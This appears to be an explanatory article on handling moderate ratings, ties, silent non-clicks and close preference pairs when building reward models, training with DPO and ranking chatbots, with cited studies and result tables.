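Five grades with cut-offs 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average keep 92% of the information. From lowest to highest, they cover 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of experiences. If the developer merges the middle three, only 63% of the information is left, slightly less than with two buttons. Merging the top two into one grade and the bottom two into another leaves 78%. The pattern that works best in reviews, with detail at the extremes and one message for the middle, is therefore the worse of these two choices.

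The damage is much smaller on a full scale. Merging the middle 46% of experiences and keeping the rest exact loses only about 5%, because the merged experiences are similar. That might be worth doing to simplify a form, but it doesn't improve the estimate.

### Silence is a poor neutral button

If few people click, a missing click is almost no evidence of whether the answer was good. In the earlier example, where 83% of answers were good and bad ones got ratings 9.5 times as often, a missing click raises the chance that the answer was good only to 83.1%. Most users who didn't click were happy, so recording their experiences as middling would be wrong.

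Counting silence as neutral also confuses the quality of answers with how readily people click. Suppose 100,000 answers get 140 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down, and the developer scores a thumbs-up as 1, a thumbs-down as 0 and silence as 0.5. The average is 0.5004. If a bigger button doubles the number of clicks and the share of thumbs-up stays at 70%, the average rises to 0.5008, which is twice as far above neutral even though the answers haven't changed.

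Context can help interpret some cases where users give no clear opinion. Peng and colleagues, who trained a reward model on people's typed replies to ChatGPT, examined a sample of the replies that expressed no clear opinion. About 86% were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, and the rest were relevant follow-up questions. They reclassified about 12,300 unclear cases as positive because the same user had responded positively after a similar request nearby in the conversation, and excluded the other unclear cases from training.

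Without the reclassified cases, the reward model's accuracy fell by two percentage points on both chat and maths questions. On sensitive requests, it chose the correct refusal 68% of the time instead of 90%, although it did better on harmless requests. So some apparently neutral reactions contained useful feedback, but the researchers needed more evidence than the lack of an opinion to reclassify them.

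A real neutral button removes the need to guess who felt neutral, but people with middling experiences may have the least reason to press it. The button would work better if the developer asked a random sample of users for a rating and most of them replied.

### Ties carry information about answers

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, where moderate ratings are ties and slight preferences. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta treated the first two grades as the same and discarded the others. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that this wastes annotators' time and useful information.

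They instead turn each label into a number Z, such as 1 if the first answer is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better and 0.5 for a tie. If the reward model predicts that people prefer the first answer with probability q, the training penalty is

−Z ln q − (1 − Z) ln(1 − q).

For a tie, the penalty is 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 1.20 when q is 0.9, so training pulls the two answers' scores together.

The method requires the labels to be right on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. With two options, 80% of labels should be 1 and the rest 0. With a tie option, 60% could be 1 and 40% could be 0.5. The average is 0.8 either way, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.06, so each label is more reliable. To help annotators use the scale correctly, Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling them that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

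They tested this with simulated labels. A large reward model estimated how likely people were to prefer each answer, and the researchers converted its estimates into labels with different numbers of grades. Two small models trained on these labels then had to pick the better answer on a separate benchmark:

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
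| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Better, same or worse | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a tie option, much as in the calculation for thumbs. On data similar to the training set, all the differences were below one point. Real annotators may also use the grades less consistently than simulated ones did.

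In a second experiment, the researchers kept the number of pairs fixed and replaced a quarter, half or three-quarters of the clear preferences with ties. Accuracy on similar data rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points, but results on the separate benchmark showed no clear pattern. Training on only ties failed completely, since a model can satisfy every tie by giving all answers the same score.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on human comparisons with seven grades, from significantly worse to significantly better. The model learns from the data how far apart two scores must be for each grade, including a band around zero for answers that are about equally good. It made 282 errors on a standard test, compared with 433 for a model trained only on which answer won.

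When it was wrong, it also scored the two answers much closer together, with an average gap of 0.5 instead of 3.8. Some of that drop may reflect a smaller scale, because different reward models' scores have no common unit. The best version of the method came first in seven of 12 comparisons with three older ways of using grades, so it isn't clear that developers should always prefer it.

The method still works well when raters are consistently too generous or too harsh. When the researchers shifted labels by one grade, accuracy hardly changed, even when they shifted every label, because the learned cut-offs adjusted. Adjusting the cut-offs couldn't correct a bias towards flattery, because that bias changes which answer raters prefer.

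Discarding ties can also make preferences look stronger than they are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) addresses this problem by including ties in the model. If 40% of people prefer answer A, 10% prefer B and 50% see no difference, discarding the ties gives A 80% of the remaining votes. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives A 65%.

Another option is to predict the whole spread of ratings. The reward model in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a probability for each rating an answer might receive. That could help a developer distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate.

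### A tie may describe the question

On websites where people compare answers from two anonymous models, 30–40% of votes are draws. Leaderboards usually treat these like draws in chess, where a draw suggests that two players are equally strong. Under the Elo system, for example, a model rated 1300 should score 0.64 on average against one rated 1200. A draw counts as 0.5, so the higher-rated model loses about 4.5 points under a common setting.

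Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested this assumption on about 160,000 votes. They went through the votes in order, predicting each from the models' current ratings and then updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved predictions by 0.5–3% on average, depending on the rating system, even though the draws still had to be predicted. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen votes didn't help.

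Draws were about 37% more common on the easiest questions than on others, and about 35% more common on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on how often draws occurred.

This is compatible with the evidence that ties help reward models. If two models name the right capital of France, a reward model should give their answers similar scores, but that doesn't show that the models are equally good at everything else. Likewise, a neutral rating could mean that a chatbot's answer was mediocre or that the question was trivial, so a developer should compare versions on similar questions.

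### When discarding close pairs helps

The best case for discarding moderate comparisons comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so training can make both less likely as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. This seems to happen most when the two answers are very similar.

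In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on half of a set of comparisons and tested them on the other half to find the most difficult pairs. Excluding those pairs raised the final assistant's win rate on a standard test by 9–16%. Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% didn't prevent the damage from training on them, so mislabelling wasn't the main problem. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 81% for one with 14 billion, so larger models may lose more when a developer discards difficult pairs.

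A difficult pair isn't necessarily a near-tie, though. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied near-ties directly, using language models' ratings of each answer. In about half the pairs, the ratings differed by less than one point. DPO worked worse on close pairs than on clear ones, but close pairs became useful when the researchers first trained with DPO on the clear pairs, then trained the model to imitate the better answer in roughly the closest tenth of pairs.

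This raised one model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%. It also did better on that measure than discarding the close pairs. But on another benchmark, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The adjusted win rate dropped to 3.8% when the researchers treated about half the pairs as close.

Close pairs can therefore show what a good answer looks like even when they reveal little about which answer is better. That presumably works only if the better answer is good, since two bad answers can also be nearly tied.

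*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) found that filtering alone, by removing pairs the model could barely tell apart, generally gave results similar to training on every pair. It improved results only for some starting models. The paper suggests that a model's own uncertainty is an imperfect guide to whether a pair is ambiguous. A developer can also keep ties in DPO by giving them their own probability, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) proposes.

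### Keeping only the labels everyone agrees on

Developers sometimes ask several people to judge each comparison and keep only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, which removes many close calls. Nie and colleagues tested this for Meta's chat characters. Three annotators judged which of two answers was more engaging, and the researchers trained reward models on different selections of these labels. They then tested the models on separate comparisons where all three annotators had agreed.

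| Training labels | Reward model that scores answers separately | Reward model that reads both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.84% | 67.08% |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 70.86% | 72.87% |
| All three labels for every comparison | 70.59% | 72.08% |
| One random label for every comparison | 70.96% | 72.50% |

Keeping only unanimous comparisons made almost no difference, even when the test contained only unanimous comparisons. With one label per comparison instead of three, a developer could label three times as many comparisons on the same budget.

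Agreement among raters mattered more for testing than for training. On a test with one random label per comparison, training seemed to improve the reward models by at most 2.4 points, compared with about four to six on the unanimous test. But a test without disputed comparisons can't measure how well a model handles them.

Nie and colleagues warn that engagement is subjective and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. Their annotators also judged every comparison they were given, unlike users, who choose when to rate an answer.

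### Choosing by purpose

How a developer should treat moderate ratings depends on what it wants to do with them:

| Goal | Best treatment of moderate ratings | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate average quality or compare versions | Use a graded scale, or at least a neutral button, and keep the neutral ratings | Two buttons keep at most 64% of the information in a bell-curve experience, and far less when nearly everyone is satisfied |
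| Use thumbs data when most people don't click | Treat silence as missing, unless the context reveals more | Silence mostly reflects people's habits |
| Train a reward model on comparisons | Keep ties and slight preferences as graded labels | They show how far apart the scores should be |
| Train an assistant with DPO | Try leaving out close pairs or imitating their better answers, and test both | Close pairs can make good answers less likely, but results vary between models |
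| Rank models across many questions | Count draws separately, and don't use them to pull ratings together | Draws often mean that the question was easy |
| Check whether a reward model has improved | Test on comparisons with several agreeing labels, and report disputed ones separately | Noisy test labels hide progress |
| Keep people trying a little-known product with public reviews | Merge experiences close to the next buyer's threshold | An exact but lukewarm review could stop the next purchase |
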